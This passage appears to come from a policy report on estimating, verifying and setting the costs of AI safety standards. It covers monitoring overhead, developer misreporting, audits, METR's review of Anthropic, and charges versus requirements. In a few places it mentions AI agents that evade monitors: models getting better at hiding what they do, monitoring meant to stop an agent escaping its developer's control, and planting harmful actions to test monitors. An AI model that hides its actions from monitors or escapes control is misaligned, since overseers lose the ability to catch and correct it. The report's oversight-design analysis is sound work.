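The paper also proposes an automatability trigger to reduce reliance on forecasts. The law would take effect only once a tool could do the required work cheaply and accurately. In the paper's sample wording, the tool must determine whether the law covers a model, with false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1%, for no more than $10,000 per model. The regulator would then observe the cost instead of predicting it. But the dangerous capability might arrive before the tool does, and the trigger covers only the costs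 its drafters thought to include.

### When the rule changes behaviour

All the data for a cost function come from the years before the standard. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why this is a problem, when he criticised the models governments used to predict the effects of economic policy. The coefficients in those models summarised how people had behaved under earlier policies. People base their choices partly on the policy they expect, so a new policy changes their behaviour and, with it, the coefficients. One of his examples was a tax credit for investment. Firms respond differently to a credit they expect to end soon than to one they expect to last, so their response to past credits can be a poor guide to how they will respond to the next one.

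If the monitoring standard covers only models above a certain capability level, the example developer could move half of its internal work to a model just below that level. It would then pay $150m for monitoring instead of the predicted $300m, and the public would get less protection than the regulator had planned.

Such responses are common. *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* (Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton, 2021) examined studies of 13 rules from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). For nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in a substantially different way than the EPA had expected.

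Firms sometimes find a better way to comply than the forecast assumed. *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates* (Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson, 1999) describes a US limit on the chemical hexachlorobenzene that officials expected to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle. Once the limit was in place, farmers took precautions and had to destroy only three cows. But firms may also find a cheaper way that achieves less. The forecast for a US workplace rule on lead assumed that companies would clean the air, but they mostly gave workers protective gear instead. The gear protected the workers, but lead levels in the plants were still extremely high several years later.

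The usual remedy is to separate facts about technology from the developer's choices. The number of chip-hours needed to monitor one chip-hour of agents' work depends mainly on technology, so a new rule probably won't change it much at first, and the regulator can estimate it from past data. But the developer chooses how much work to run on monitored models, so the regulator needs a model of that decision, like those earlier in this report, to predict the amount.

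### How earlier forecasts turned out

AI standards are too new to have a record of predicted and actual costs, but environmental and workplace rules have one. The published version of the Harrington study, *On the accuracy of regulatory cost estimates* (2000), covers 28 rules. Regulators overestimated the total cost of 14 and underestimated only three. The 1999 version breaks down 25 rules in more detail, and counts a forecast as accurate if the actual figure was within 25% of it or within the forecast's own error range.

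| What regulators predicted | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction in pollution or exposure | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Many rules had a lower total cost than forecast because firms did less than the regulator expected. A 1976 rule on coke ovens cost industry far less than forecast, mainly because many firms did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues found that estimates of the cost per unit by the EPA and the US workplace safety agency were too low about as often as they were too high. If an AI standard costs less than predicted, the regulator should check how much monitoring and testing developers did before concluding that safety was cheap.

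Later reviews find a weaker tendency to overestimate costs. *Retrospective Analysis of US Federal Environmental Regulation* reports 34 comparisons that suggest a slight tendency to overestimate both costs and benefits. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) cites a US government review of 40 rules in which 16 estimates were too high, 12 too low and 12 about right. Some of those rules also appear in the Harrington study, so the two counts are not independent.

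Simpson, who worked at the EPA, also argues that a majority of overestimates does not prove bias. Suppose a regulator predicts that five rules will cost $100m each, but four cost $75m each and one costs $200m. It overestimated four of the five costs, yet its average forecast was correct. Averaging the ratio of predicted to actual cost is misleading too. If two rules are each predicted to cost $100m but actually cost $50m and $150m, the ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average 1.33 even though the predicted total was correct.

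Simpson tested 18 pairs of forecasts and outcomes and could not reject the hypothesis that the forecasts were unbiased. With so few pairs, the test could easily have missed a moderate bias. But his broader conclusion, that the estimates are more inaccurate than biased, is a good reason not to cut every forecast by a standard percentage.

### Sulphur dioxide and nuclear power

The best-known overestimate concerns the US programme that began in 1995 to reduce sulphur dioxide from power plants. Each plant needed a permit for every ton it emitted and could buy or sell permits. Industry had predicted reductions would cost as much as $1,500 a ton, but in 1997 permits sold for about $100.

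*Sulfur Dioxide Control by Electric Utilities* (Carlson, Burtraw and colleagues, 2000) estimated cost functions for the plants and found that most of the fall in costs had causes other than the permit market, which supporters had credited. In the decade before 1995, technical improvements cut the cost of removing another ton by almost $50 at a typical plant, and cheaper fuel cut it by about $200. The paper also notes that the early forecasts mostly referred to a later and stricter phase of the programme, so comparing them directly with 1997 prices exaggerates the error.

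Much of the cheaper fuel was low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana. The government had deregulated railways years earlier, and *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* (Schmalensee and Stavins, 2012) reports that rail rates for this coal to the Midwest fell by more than half between 1979 and 1993. About half of the 263 generating units in the first phase complied mainly by switching or blending coal, and only a tenth installed equipment to remove sulphur from smoke. A forecaster who studied only that equipment would have missed the main source of savings.

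The programme's permit prices hardly moved for ten years. Then the government set out to tighten the limit, and prices rose above $1,200 in 2005. In July 2008 a court struck down the new rule, and prices fell from $315 to $115 that day. By 2012 a permit cost 56 cents. A regulator could have learned almost nothing about these changes from the first ten years of data, because the rules had stayed the same during that time.

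The cost of nuclear power rose under regulation, and *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* attributes a large share of the increase to safety rules that became stricter and kept changing. It cites estimates that the premium for nuclear-grade quality control accounts for 23% of the cost of concrete in nuclear plants and 41% of the cost of steel. Those percentages cover only two materials, so they don't show how much of the total increase was due to regulation.

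The form of the rules probably explains much of the difference. The sulphur programme set a limit and let companies find the cheapest way to meet it, while nuclear builders had to follow detailed procedures. An AI standard that prescribes one monitoring method and tightens it every year could well become more expensive to meet, as nuclear construction did, even if the underlying technology gets cheaper.

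### Predicting a year that has already happened

The simplest test of stability is to leave the latest year out when fitting the cost function. Suppose the regulator has four years of safety budgets from five developers. It fits the function to the first three years, then predicts each developer's budget in the fourth from that year's actual prices and outputs. For comparison, it also makes a naive prediction that each budget will grow at the same rate as the year before.

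Suppose the example developer's safety budget was $250m in the second year, $380m in the third and $560m in the fourth. The naive method predicts 380 × 380/250, or $578m, for the fourth year, which is 3% too high. If the cost function predicts $450m, which is 20% too low, it is less accurate than the naive method, even though the regulator used the fourth year's prices in the cost function and only the two earlier budgets in the naive method.

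The regulator should repeat the comparison for all five developers, since one close guess may be luck. If the function's estimates are too low for some developers and too high for others, the data are probably noisy. If they are too low for all five, something that affects the whole industry has changed. Before using the function for real forecasts, the regulator should rerun the test with the prices it would have predicted at the time, because even a stable function gives bad forecasts if nobody can predict chip prices.

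Next, the regulator adds the hidden year and fits the function again. Suppose the coefficient on safety is 0.12 with three years of data, 0.07 with four and 0.02 with five. With a standard error of 0.05, neither drop is strong evidence of a change on its own. But each estimate shares most of its data with the one before, so the newest year must differ quite a lot from the earlier ones to shift it. Another drop of the same size would make the coefficient negative, implying that more safety lowers total cost. The regulator should then stop using the function to estimate the cost of safety until it finds the reason.

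How the coefficients change can suggest a cause. If the coefficient on compute rises while the one on wages falls, AI agents may be replacing staff. If the coefficients jump when a rule is announced or takes effect, developers are probably responding to the rule. Regulators have an early chance to look for such a jump in January 2026, when California's law took effect, but so much else changed that year that they may not be able to attribute a jump to the law.

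Economists also use a formal version of this check, the Chow test. It tests whether separate coefficients for the early and late years fit the data much better than a single set does. With six coefficients per set, fitting two sets means estimating 12 coefficients from only 20 observations. At the usual 5% level, the test would then detect a break only if the sum of squared errors were about 3.7 times as large with one set as with two. It could miss quite large changes, so passing it is weak evidence of stability.

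None of these tests can rule out the problem Lucas described. A cost function can predict every past year correctly and still fail as soon as a federal standard takes effect, because no year in the data had one.

### What a regulator can use when the test fails

With so little data, the cost function will probably fail at least one of these tests. The regulator can still use the cost ratio of a single safeguard for about a year, because next year's covered compute is fairly predictable. Developers like Anthropic book most of their chips 12 to 18 months ahead. If the example developer plans $4.5bn of covered compute and the monitoring overhead is between 10% and the current 20%, monitoring will cost between $450m and $900m.

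Over two years the range gets much wider. With $13.5bn of covered compute and an overhead between 5% and 20%, the bill could be from $675m to $2.7bn. Measuring the overhead again every few months would narrow that range more than using a more elaborate formula. The upper figures also assume that the overhead doesn't rise, which it might if new models became better at hiding what they do.

A ranking of standards by cost can hold even when the cost estimates are poor. Suppose the regulator is choosing between the monitoring and a six-week release delay that costs the developer $300m. Next year monitoring will cost more than the delay at any overhead from 10% to 20%. The order would reverse only if the overhead fell below 6.7%, or if the cost of the delay grew by more than the cost of monitoring did. A regulator that publishes these reversal points with its ranking can tell from the next measurement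 whether it needs to reconsider the ranking.

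## Checking the cost figures developers report

The regulator gets most of its data from the developers, who know that their answers will affect the rule. Suppose the regulator will adopt the example standard only if the incremental cost to the example developer is below $600m, and the true figure is $500m. If the developer claims that testing would delay its release by ten weeks instead of six, the estimate rises to $700m and the regulator drops the standard. The developer can exaggerate the delay without falsifying any records, because the delay is a forecast.

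A developer that wants a rule its rivals cannot afford has an incentive to understate the cost instead. The tests, audits and reports in the standard cost $50m, which is 10% of revenue for a company that earns $500m a year. If the example developer reports $15m, the cost to the smaller company looks like 3% of its revenue, and the regulator is more likely to adopt the rule.

Even an honest developer can make a standard's added cost look too high if it reports a cautiously low figure for its current safety effort. Anthropic, for example, described its figure of 6% for safety's share of research compute as conservative, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. If the true share was higher, a regulator who relies on the 6% figure will overestimate how much a standard would add to Anthropic's costs.

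### Raising rivals' costs

Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) why a company might welcome an expense. If a rule costs its rivals more than it costs the company, they raise their prices or sell less, and the company can charge more. The company gains if the price it can charge at its current sales volume rises by more than its average cost.

The example standard costs the example developer $500m a year, or 2.5% of its revenue. If the standard let the developer raise prices by 4% without losing customers, it would collect another $800m and gain $300m overall. If it could raise prices by only 2%, it would lose $100m overall.

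Critics suspect large AI developers of this strategy. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute warns against letting them form a "safety cartel". OpenAI and Anthropic have both warned US policymakers about Chinese open-weight models, which customers can download and run more cheaply on their own machines. Mozilla estimated in September that these models were only about four months behind the leading closed American ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* connects Anthropic's call for a slowdown to the economist George Stigler's argument that industries usually obtain the regulation that governs them and benefit from it.

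The usual reply is that the companies' concern is sincere and has cost them money. Von Thun himself thinks many of their views on safety are genuine. Amodei has listed decisions that hurt Anthropic commercially, such as supporting California's frontier AI law, delaying Mythos, strictly filtering biology questions and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, agrees that these decisions were expensive, but thinks the company had to make several of them for other reasons. Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, points to its draft federal bill, which would override significant parts of state law.

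Delaying Mythos cost Anthropic sales without raising anyone else's costs, so the delay is fairly good evidence that Anthropic was sincere. Anthropic also supports export controls on chips, but these raise its Chinese rivals' costs, so its support could be sincere or self-interested.

Even a sincere company can give a misleading cost figure, so a regulator doesn't need to settle whether the developer is sincere. It is more useful to ask which competitors keep the developer's prices down and what the rule would cost them. A testing rule that costs every large developer the same share of revenue gives none of them much advantage. A rule that mainly restricts cheap open-weight models could give them one, so the regulator should get its cost figures for that rule from the companies that make those models.

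### Menus of contracts

*Regulating a Monopolist with Unknown Costs* (Baron and Myerson, 1982) shows how a regulator can get a firm to reveal its costs by offering it a choice. Suppose a regulator gives developers a tax credit for monitoring their internal models. The regulator knows that monitoring all of a developer's $1.5bn of internal inference would cost either $150m or $300m, but doesn't know which. If it just asks, every developer will answer $300m.

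Instead, the regulator offers a credit of $240m for monitoring everything or $180m for monitoring 60%. A developer with high costs would lose $60m on full monitoring and break even on 60%, so it chooses 60%. A developer with low costs would earn $90m either way, so adding $1m to the larger credit would lead it to choose full monitoring. The regulator can then tell from each developer's choice whether its costs are high or low.

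The regulator has to leave the low-cost developer some profit to get it to report its costs truthfully. The regulator can reduce this profit by requiring less of the high-cost developer, which makes pretending to have high costs less attractive.

| Monitoring by a high-cost developer | Its credit | Credit for full monitoring | Low-cost developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $300m | $300m | $150m |
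| 60% | $180m | $240m | $90m |
| 40% | $120m | $210m | $60m |

The regulator therefore has to tolerate either a large payment to the low-cost developer or weak monitoring at the high-cost one. The best compromise depends on how likely a developer is to have low or high costs, which the regulator may not know.

Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole considered a regulator who can see what a firm spent but not how hard it tried to save money (*Using Cost Observation to Regulate Firms*, 1986). That regulator might let each developer choose between a flat $200m and $60m plus 80% of its actual cost. A low-cost developer takes the flat sum and keeps every further dollar it saves. A high-cost developer chooses the partial refund and just breaks even, but it has little reason to economise because it keeps only 20 cents of each dollar it saves. It also has a reason to report other computing as monitoring,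 so the scheme works only if someone audits the reported costs.

AI regulators may be unable to offer developers money, but they can offer a shorter wait before release. Suppose a developer may either monitor everything and wait four weeks, or monitor 60% and wait six weeks. Monitoring everything costs a low-cost developer $150m and a high-cost developer $300m, and monitoring 60% costs each of them 60% as much. If each week of delay costs $50m, the low-cost developer's total is $350m under the first option and $390m under the second, so it monitors everything. The high-cost developer's total is $500m or $480m, so it monitors 60%. However, a high-cost developer that loses $70m a week would also monitor everything to avoid the longer delay, and the regulator would wrongly conclude that its monitoring costs were low.

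### Comparison with other developers

A regulator can also judge each developer by what the others spend. Andrei Shleifer proposed this in *A Theory of Yardstick Competition* (1985) for local monopolies such as hospitals. Suppose the example developer reports a monitoring overhead of 20%, and two rivals, B and C, report 12% and 8%. Each of the three spends $1.5bn on internal inference and gets a tax credit based on the mean overhead of the other two.

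| Developer | Reported overhead | Mean of the other two | Cost | Credit | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example developer | 20% | 10% | $300m | $150m | −$150m |
| B | 12% | 14% | $180m | $210m | +$30m |
| C | 8% | 16% | $120m | $240m | +$120m |

The example developer gains nothing by exaggerating its overhead. If it reports 30%, its own credit stays at $150m, while B's and C's each rise by $75m. If it cuts its overhead by five percentage points, it keeps the whole $75m saving. The regulator doesn't need to know in advance what monitoring should cost.

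The method fails if developers collude. If all three developers agree to report 30%, each gets a credit of $450m, and together they receive $750m more than they spend. No developer would gain by breaking the agreement, because its report never affects its own credit. In Shleifer's model the regulator observes actual costs, so colluding firms would have to waste real money to inflate the figures. A regulator who relies on unverified reports lacks that protection. Identical figures, or figures that all rise just before the regulator sets the credit, are a warning sign of collusion.

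A developer can also use the method to hurt its rivals. If C reports 2% instead of 8%, its own credit doesn't change, but the example developer and B each lose $45m.

Real differences between developers cause a less obvious error. Suppose monitoring adds 24% to the cost of agents that use tools and 4% to the cost of all other work, at every developer. If these agents account for 80% of the example developer's internal inference, 40% of B's and 20% of C's, the developers' overheads are 20%, 12% and 8%. All three are equally efficient, but the example developer loses $150m because more of its work uses these agents. The regulator can fix this by comparing overheads separately for each kind of work, but with only three developers to compare, it can't correct for many such differences.

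A low overhead may also mean poor monitoring. The regulator can test this by planting harmful actions in the agents' work and counting how many each developer's monitor catches. If C's monitor catches half as many as the others, C's 8% overhead is not a fair benchmark.

### The ratchet effect

Soviet planners often raised a factory's target after it had a good year, so managers learned to hold back production. Economists call this the ratchet effect. It can also arise with safety standards, because a developer that shows it can comply cheaply may face a stricter rule the next year.

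Suppose the example developer could spend $200m to develop a technique that halves its monitoring overhead, saving $150m a year. If the standard stays the same for three years, the developer gains $250m. If the regulator tightens the standard after one year until monitoring again costs $300m a year, the developer loses $50m on the technique and would do better not to develop it.

A developer could also create a cheaper monitoring technique and hide it. It would keep reporting $300m of monitoring costs but use half of the chips counted in that figure for capability research. A regulator should suspect this if published research shows that monitoring has become much cheaper but the developer's reported overhead hardly falls.

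The ratchet effect can also undermine a menu of contracts. Suppose the regulator offers a choice of the $240m or $180m credit for one year, then uses what it learns to set later payments. A low-cost developer that chooses full monitoring earns $90m in the first year, but from the second year the regulator pays it only its true cost of $150m, so it earns nothing more. If it pretends to have high costs, it earns $90m every year, or $270m over three years.

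The regulator would have to offer a first-year credit of about $420m to get an honest choice at the start. But a high-cost developer could accept that credit, earn $120m and leave the scheme when the credit fell. Laffont and Tirole analysed this strategy in 1988 and called it "take-the-money-and-run".

The standard remedy is for the regulator to promise not to tighten the rule for several years, or to tighten it only in response to evidence of harm or to other developers' costs. Regulators may find it hard to make such a promise about AI, because a standard that is adequate today could be dangerously weak in a year. A promise that covers only the tax credit is safer, because the regulator can still raise the safety requirement while letting a developer keep what it gained by finding a cheaper method.

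### Compute logs and audits

Audits check a developer's figures against its records. The most detailed proposal for auditing how AI companies use compute is Dean and Larsen's, published on 17 November 2026. The proposal is meant to verify that companies have slowed capability research, but most of it would also help a regulator check costs.

In their plan, a company first logs every workload on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the chip type, the time, and the person or account responsible. Research entries also include the code and datasets, and link to any agents or further jobs the work started. Inference entries record the model, the amount of text, whether the results feed into training, and the transcript unless the customer's terms prevent the company from keeping it.

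Each monitoring entry also links to the workloads being monitored, so an auditor can calculate the overhead. At $2 per chip-hour, the example developer's $300m of monitoring should appear as 150 million chip-hours linked to 750 million hours of monitored work, an overhead of 20%. If only 90 million of the monitoring hours have links, the verified overhead is 12%, and the developer has to explain how it spent the other $120m.

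Next, the company converts the chip-hours to a common unit and sorts the workloads into capabilities and other work. AI systems do some of the sorting and people do the rest. The company also estimates how much compute was idle, including spare chips and new racks it had not yet used.

The company would then publish the results, perhaps every two weeks. In Dean and Larsen's invented example, capability research takes 64% of compute, and another 2% serves customers but also produces training data. The disclosure would explain the method, list discrepancies that the auditor couldn't resolve and estimate the error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects that the company says do not improve capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute.

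A sample of 30 is likely to catch large errors. If 10% of the compute in this category really went to capability research, and the auditor always recognised such work, the sample would include at least one mislabelled project 96% of the time. If the true share were 2%, a single sample would catch it only 45% of the time, but four fortnightly samples would catch it 91% of the time. These odds assume that project descriptions are truthful, so the auditor should check the descriptions against the code.

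Finally, an outside auditor verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen want companies to publish it in documents that carry legal liability, such as financial disclosures. They expect chief executives and boards would then check the figures more carefully.

Dean and Larsen do not claim that the basic method is enough. Executives could lie, and staff could deceive the executives. A company could also use chips outside the logging system or describe capability research as something else, and both could happen without anyone deliberately lying. Dean and Larsen consider the basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, which would give companies strong reasons to cheat. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6%.

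If that means 6% of all compute, it is small enough to verify a slowdown like the one in their example, which cuts capability research from 66% of compute to 20%. But it is too large for estimating the cost of safety work, because 6% of the example developer's compute is $600m, more than the $360m of compute it uses for safety.

A regulator would also need to change the sampling before using it to check costs. Dean and Larsen sample only projects outside capabilities, to catch disguised capability research. A developer that wants its safety costs to look low would disguise safety work as capability research, so the regulator should sample capability projects as well. The logs cover only compute, not the costs of staff and delay. They also can't show whether a developer could have done the same monitoring for less, so the regulator still needs to compare developers.

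Who chooses and pays the auditor also matters. A draft US bill from June 2026 would have made developers hire auditors licensed by a federal body, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. An auditor that a developer chooses and pays may lose its client if it finds too many problems. Esther Duflo and colleagues tested this in a 2013 study of pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. They assigned some auditors to plants at random, paid them from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were far less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit.

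Audits can also expose trade secrets, which gives AI developers a reason to limit what an auditor may see or publish. Nuclear inspections raised a similar problem. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* reports that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven, and that they disagreed partly because inspections allowed espionage as well as providing assurance. The treaty they signed left out underground tests, which were the hardest to verify.

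### METR's review of Anthropic

The evaluator METR recently compared Anthropic's public statements about how much AI speeds up its research with the company's private records. An auditor checking safety costs would face many of the same problems.

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR received test scores for unreleased models, internal training data and interviews with researchers. It also read a private version of the *Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic had published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic could refuse individual requests, and that METR neither asked to try the unreleased models nor got the chance to.

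The public and private versions differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes the company's early warning threshold as the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

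In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed the threshold. METR also concluded that the public version "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

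Anthropic's public statement was consistent with its central estimate, which the company believed was more likely too high than too low. But readers could not tell how close the estimate was to the threshold. A developer's statement about its costs can mislead in the same way. If a standard exempts developers whose costs would exceed 5% of revenue, a regulator should ask for the estimate and its range, not just a statement that the cost is above 5%.

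Anthropic could redact any non-public information, but METR could say whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted material. METR wrote in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks. That analysis could help a regulator see how far staff and compute can replace each other.

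Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement published in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is a reasonable argument against publishing them, but not against giving them to a regulator that keeps them confidential.

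METR has worked under several sets of terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), its October review of another part of the August report, relied only on the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions. The reviewers with the most access had the most to leave out, so the number of redactions is a poor measure of how open a developer has been.

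Outside reviewers can catch errors in what developers report. In an earlier review in May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a negative one. METR considered the evidence in the company's February report inadequate but agreed with the conclusion because of other evidence that had appeared since.

Even with good access, METR remained very uncertain. It would not have been surprised if the doubling in Anthropic's pace of improvement was actually an increase by a factor of 1.3 or 3. In informal polls, staff said that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR treated this figure as very loose evidence. A regulator should be similarly wary when staff estimate how many hours they lose to a safety rule.

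METR takes no payment for its reviews, but companies give it access and free use of their models, and Anthropic invited it in. An auditor that needs an invitation has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. A regulator can remove that reason by giving auditors a legal right of access.

### What to demand from a developer

The regulator should start by checking that the logs are complete. The example developer spends $10bn a year on compute, so at $2 per chip-hour its logs should contain about 5 billion chip-hours. If they contain 4.7 billion, $600m of compute is missing, and the regulator can't rely on any percentage calculated from the logs until the developer accounts for it.

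| What to demand | What it verifies |
|---|---|
| Bills from chip suppliers and cloud companies, including outside compute | That the logs cover everything the developer pays for |
| Logs that link each monitoring job to the work it monitors | The overhead, and that the monitoring took place |
| Random samples of safety and capability projects, with their code | That the developer has not moved costs into or out of safety |
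| Payroll and working-time records | Staff costs, which compute logs leave out |
| Results from planted harmful actions | That a low overhead does not come from weak monitoring |
| Release schedules with and without the required tests | How much of a delay the standard causes |
| Budgets and plans from before the regulator announced the rule | What the developer would have done anyway |
| Forecasts given to the board and to investors | That the developer did not prepare a different figure for the regulator |
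| The cost of meeting last year's standard with today's methods | Savings that the developer may be hiding |
| Unredacted versions of public reports, with ranges for key estimates | That the public summary matches the private evidence |

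## Setting the standard when costs are uncertain

Even after checking the developers' figures, a regulator will know the cost of a standard only within a range. The incremental cost of the example standard was $500m in the central case but could have been anywhere from $150m to $1,050m. The regulator still has to decide how strict to make the standard.

### The marginal rule

A regulator that knows the costs should tighten the standard until one more step would cost as much as the harm it would prevent. Suppose the regulator rates the example developer's safety on a scale from 0 to 10, where 0 is the level the developer would reach without any rule. Each level costs more to add than the one before and prevents less additional harm. The figures are in millions of dollars a year.

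| Level | Marginal cost | Marginal benefit | Total benefit minus total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 210 | 350 | 735 |
| 5 | 250 | 250 | 875 |
| 7 | 290 | 150 | 735 |
| 9 | 330 | 50 | 315 |

Level 5 is best. Level 9 would pass a simple cost-benefit test, because its benefits exceed its costs by $315m, but it would leave society $560m a year worse off than level 5. A regulator should therefore compare neighbouring levels instead of asking only whether a standard is better than no standard.

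Now suppose the marginal cost at every level is equally likely to be $100m higher or $100m lower than the table shows. The regulator can apply the same rule to the averages, so level 5 is still the best fixed requirement. It costs $1bn on average, but the true cost is either $500m or $1.5bn. If the regulator had known the true cost, it would have chosen about level 3.6 in the expensive case and 6.4 in the cheap one.

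### A charge or a requirement

The developer will probably learn its true costs before the regulator does. The regulator could use that knowledge by charging the developer for risk instead of requiring a fixed safety level. If the developer pays $250m for each level it falls short of level 10, it will improve safety until the next level would cost more than $250m.

The economist Martin Weitzman, in *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974), worked out when a charge is better than a requirement. The charge's advantage is

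σ²(B″ + C″) / (2C″²)

Here σ² is the variance of marginal cost, C″ is the slope of marginal cost and B″ is the slope of marginal benefit, which is negative. In the example, σ is 100, C″ is 20 and B″ is −50, all in $m. The formula gives −375, so the requirement is better by $375m a year.

The charge does worse because it makes the level of safety vary too much. If costs are low, the developer goes to level 10, and if they are high, it stays at level 0. The charge saves $250m in costs on average, because the developer does more when safety is cheap. But the first five levels prevent much more harm than the last five, so the variation also loses $625m of benefit.

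If marginal benefit fell by only $5m per level, each of the ten levels would be worth about the same, and the swing would do little damage.

| Slope of marginal benefit | Costs saved by the charge | Benefit lost | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| −50 | $250m | $625m | Requirement, by $375m |
| −5 | $250m | $62.5m | Charge, by $187.5m |

In general, the requirement is better if marginal benefit is steeper than marginal cost. Uncertainty about the benefits doesn't affect this comparison as long as it is unrelated to uncertainty about the costs. But a model that turns out to be more dangerous than expected may also be harder to make safe. A developer facing a charge would then do less safety work, even though that work would be more valuable. If benefits were as uncertain as costs and the correlation between them were 0.5, the charge would lose $250m of its advantage, and the requirement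 would be better even with a marginal benefit slope of −5.

The charge compares better with the requirement when there are several developers, because low costs at one may offset high costs at another. Suppose five similar developers together face the steep curves above. If their costs are unrelated, the lost benefit falls from $625m to $125m, and the charge is better by $125m. If the correlation between their costs is above 0.25, the requirement is better again. A correlation that high seems likely for AI developers, because they buy similar chips and compete for the same researchers.

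### Which case catastrophic risk resembles

A catastrophe may well resemble the steep case. Weitzman gives the example of a defence just strong enough to neutralise an opponent's attack, where any weaker defence fails and extra strength adds little. Monitoring that has to stop an AI agent from escaping its developer's control could work the same way. Greater harm also makes the slope steeper. If every benefit in the flat case were ten times as large, the slope would change from −5 to −50.

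The argument for the flat case is that expected harm is proportional to probability. If each level reduces the chance of a catastrophe by the same amount, each is worth the same, however terrible the catastrophe. Economists often prefer a carbon tax to an emissions cap for a related reason. Weitzman (2018) explains in *Prices or Quantities Dominate Banking and Borrowing* that five or ten years of emissions are a tiny fraction of the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere, so each ton avoided in that time is worth about the same.

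Nobody has measured either slope for AI safety, which is a serious objection to using the formula at all. The formula also assumes that the marginal curves are straight lines and that an error in estimating costs shifts the whole cost curve up or down. *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty* identifies these as key assumptions in the early research on pollution, and instead uses curved functions estimated from data.

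The regulator can still compare how badly each choice could go wrong. Weitzman thought planners who were unsure of the slopes would often prefer a fixed quantity to a charge, because a charge can go disastrously wrong in many more situations. Kang (2026), in *Prices vs. Quantities*, reaches a similar result for a regulator who wants the best outcome in the worst case. The regulator knows the average benefit that people create for others by consuming something, such as a vaccine, but not who creates most of it. The best policy is a minimum quantity, even if the regulator could choose any schedule of payments.

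In Kang's model, a subsidy is better than a minimum requirement if the people who want the product most also create the largest benefits for others. The model is about consumers, so it applies to AI developers only by analogy. A subsidy would be better if the developers most willing to invest in safety have the most dangerous AI systems, and a minimum requirement would be better if the most reckless developers have them.

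A requirement is also easier to enforce than a charge, because the regulator only has to check whether the developer has met it. Collecting a charge requires measuring how much risk remains. A requirement therefore seems the safer choice for catastrophic risk until someone measures the slopes. A charge suits common harms such as bad advice, which happen often enough to count.

### Combining the two

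The regulator can also combine a requirement with a charge. *Effluent charges and licenses under uncertainty* (Roberts and Spence, 1976) proposed this for pollution. Firms hold permits, but they can emit more than the permits allow by paying a charge, and they receive a payment for permits they don't use.

In the steep example, the regulator could require level 5, charge the developer $320m for each level it falls short, and pay it $180m for each extra level. If costs are high, the marginal cost at level 5 is $350m, which is more than the charge, so the developer drops to level 3.5 and pays $480m. If costs are low, it goes up to level 6.5 and receives $270m. The average net benefit is $946m, compared with $875m under the requirement alone and $500m under the charge alone.

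A well-designed mixture does at least as well as either instrument alone, because the regulator can set the charge so high that the mixture becomes a requirement, or drop the requirement and keep only the charge. But Kennedy, Laplante and Whittinton (2010) note in *Simple Pricing Schemes for Pollution Control with Asymmetric Information* that regulators rarely use the more inventive pricing schemes economists have proposed. For catastrophic hazards, the regulator could also set a minimum, such as level 3, that no developer can pay to go below.

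### Four forms of standard

So far we have assumed that the regulator can observe a safety level. Real standards have to refer to something more concrete, and the regulator needs to know different things for each type of standard.

| Form | What the regulator must know | How it goes wrong | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of spending on safety | The research budget and which work counts as safety | Developers relabel other work | Safety spending jumps, but staff and projects hardly change |
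| Required safeguard | Which safeguard works and where it must run | Developers run it badly, or a better one appears | Planted harmful actions get through, or the overhead stays high while published methods get cheaper |
| Required test result | Which test predicts real harm | Developers train for the test | Models that pass still cause incidents |
| Limit on risk | The risk itself | Assessors guess, or give in to pressure | Assessors disagree widely about the same developer |

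If regulators set a limit on risk, the developer bears most of the uncertainty, because it must spend whatever it takes to stay within the limit. If they instead require a set share of its spending to go to safety, the cost is fairly predictable and the public bears the uncertainty about safety.

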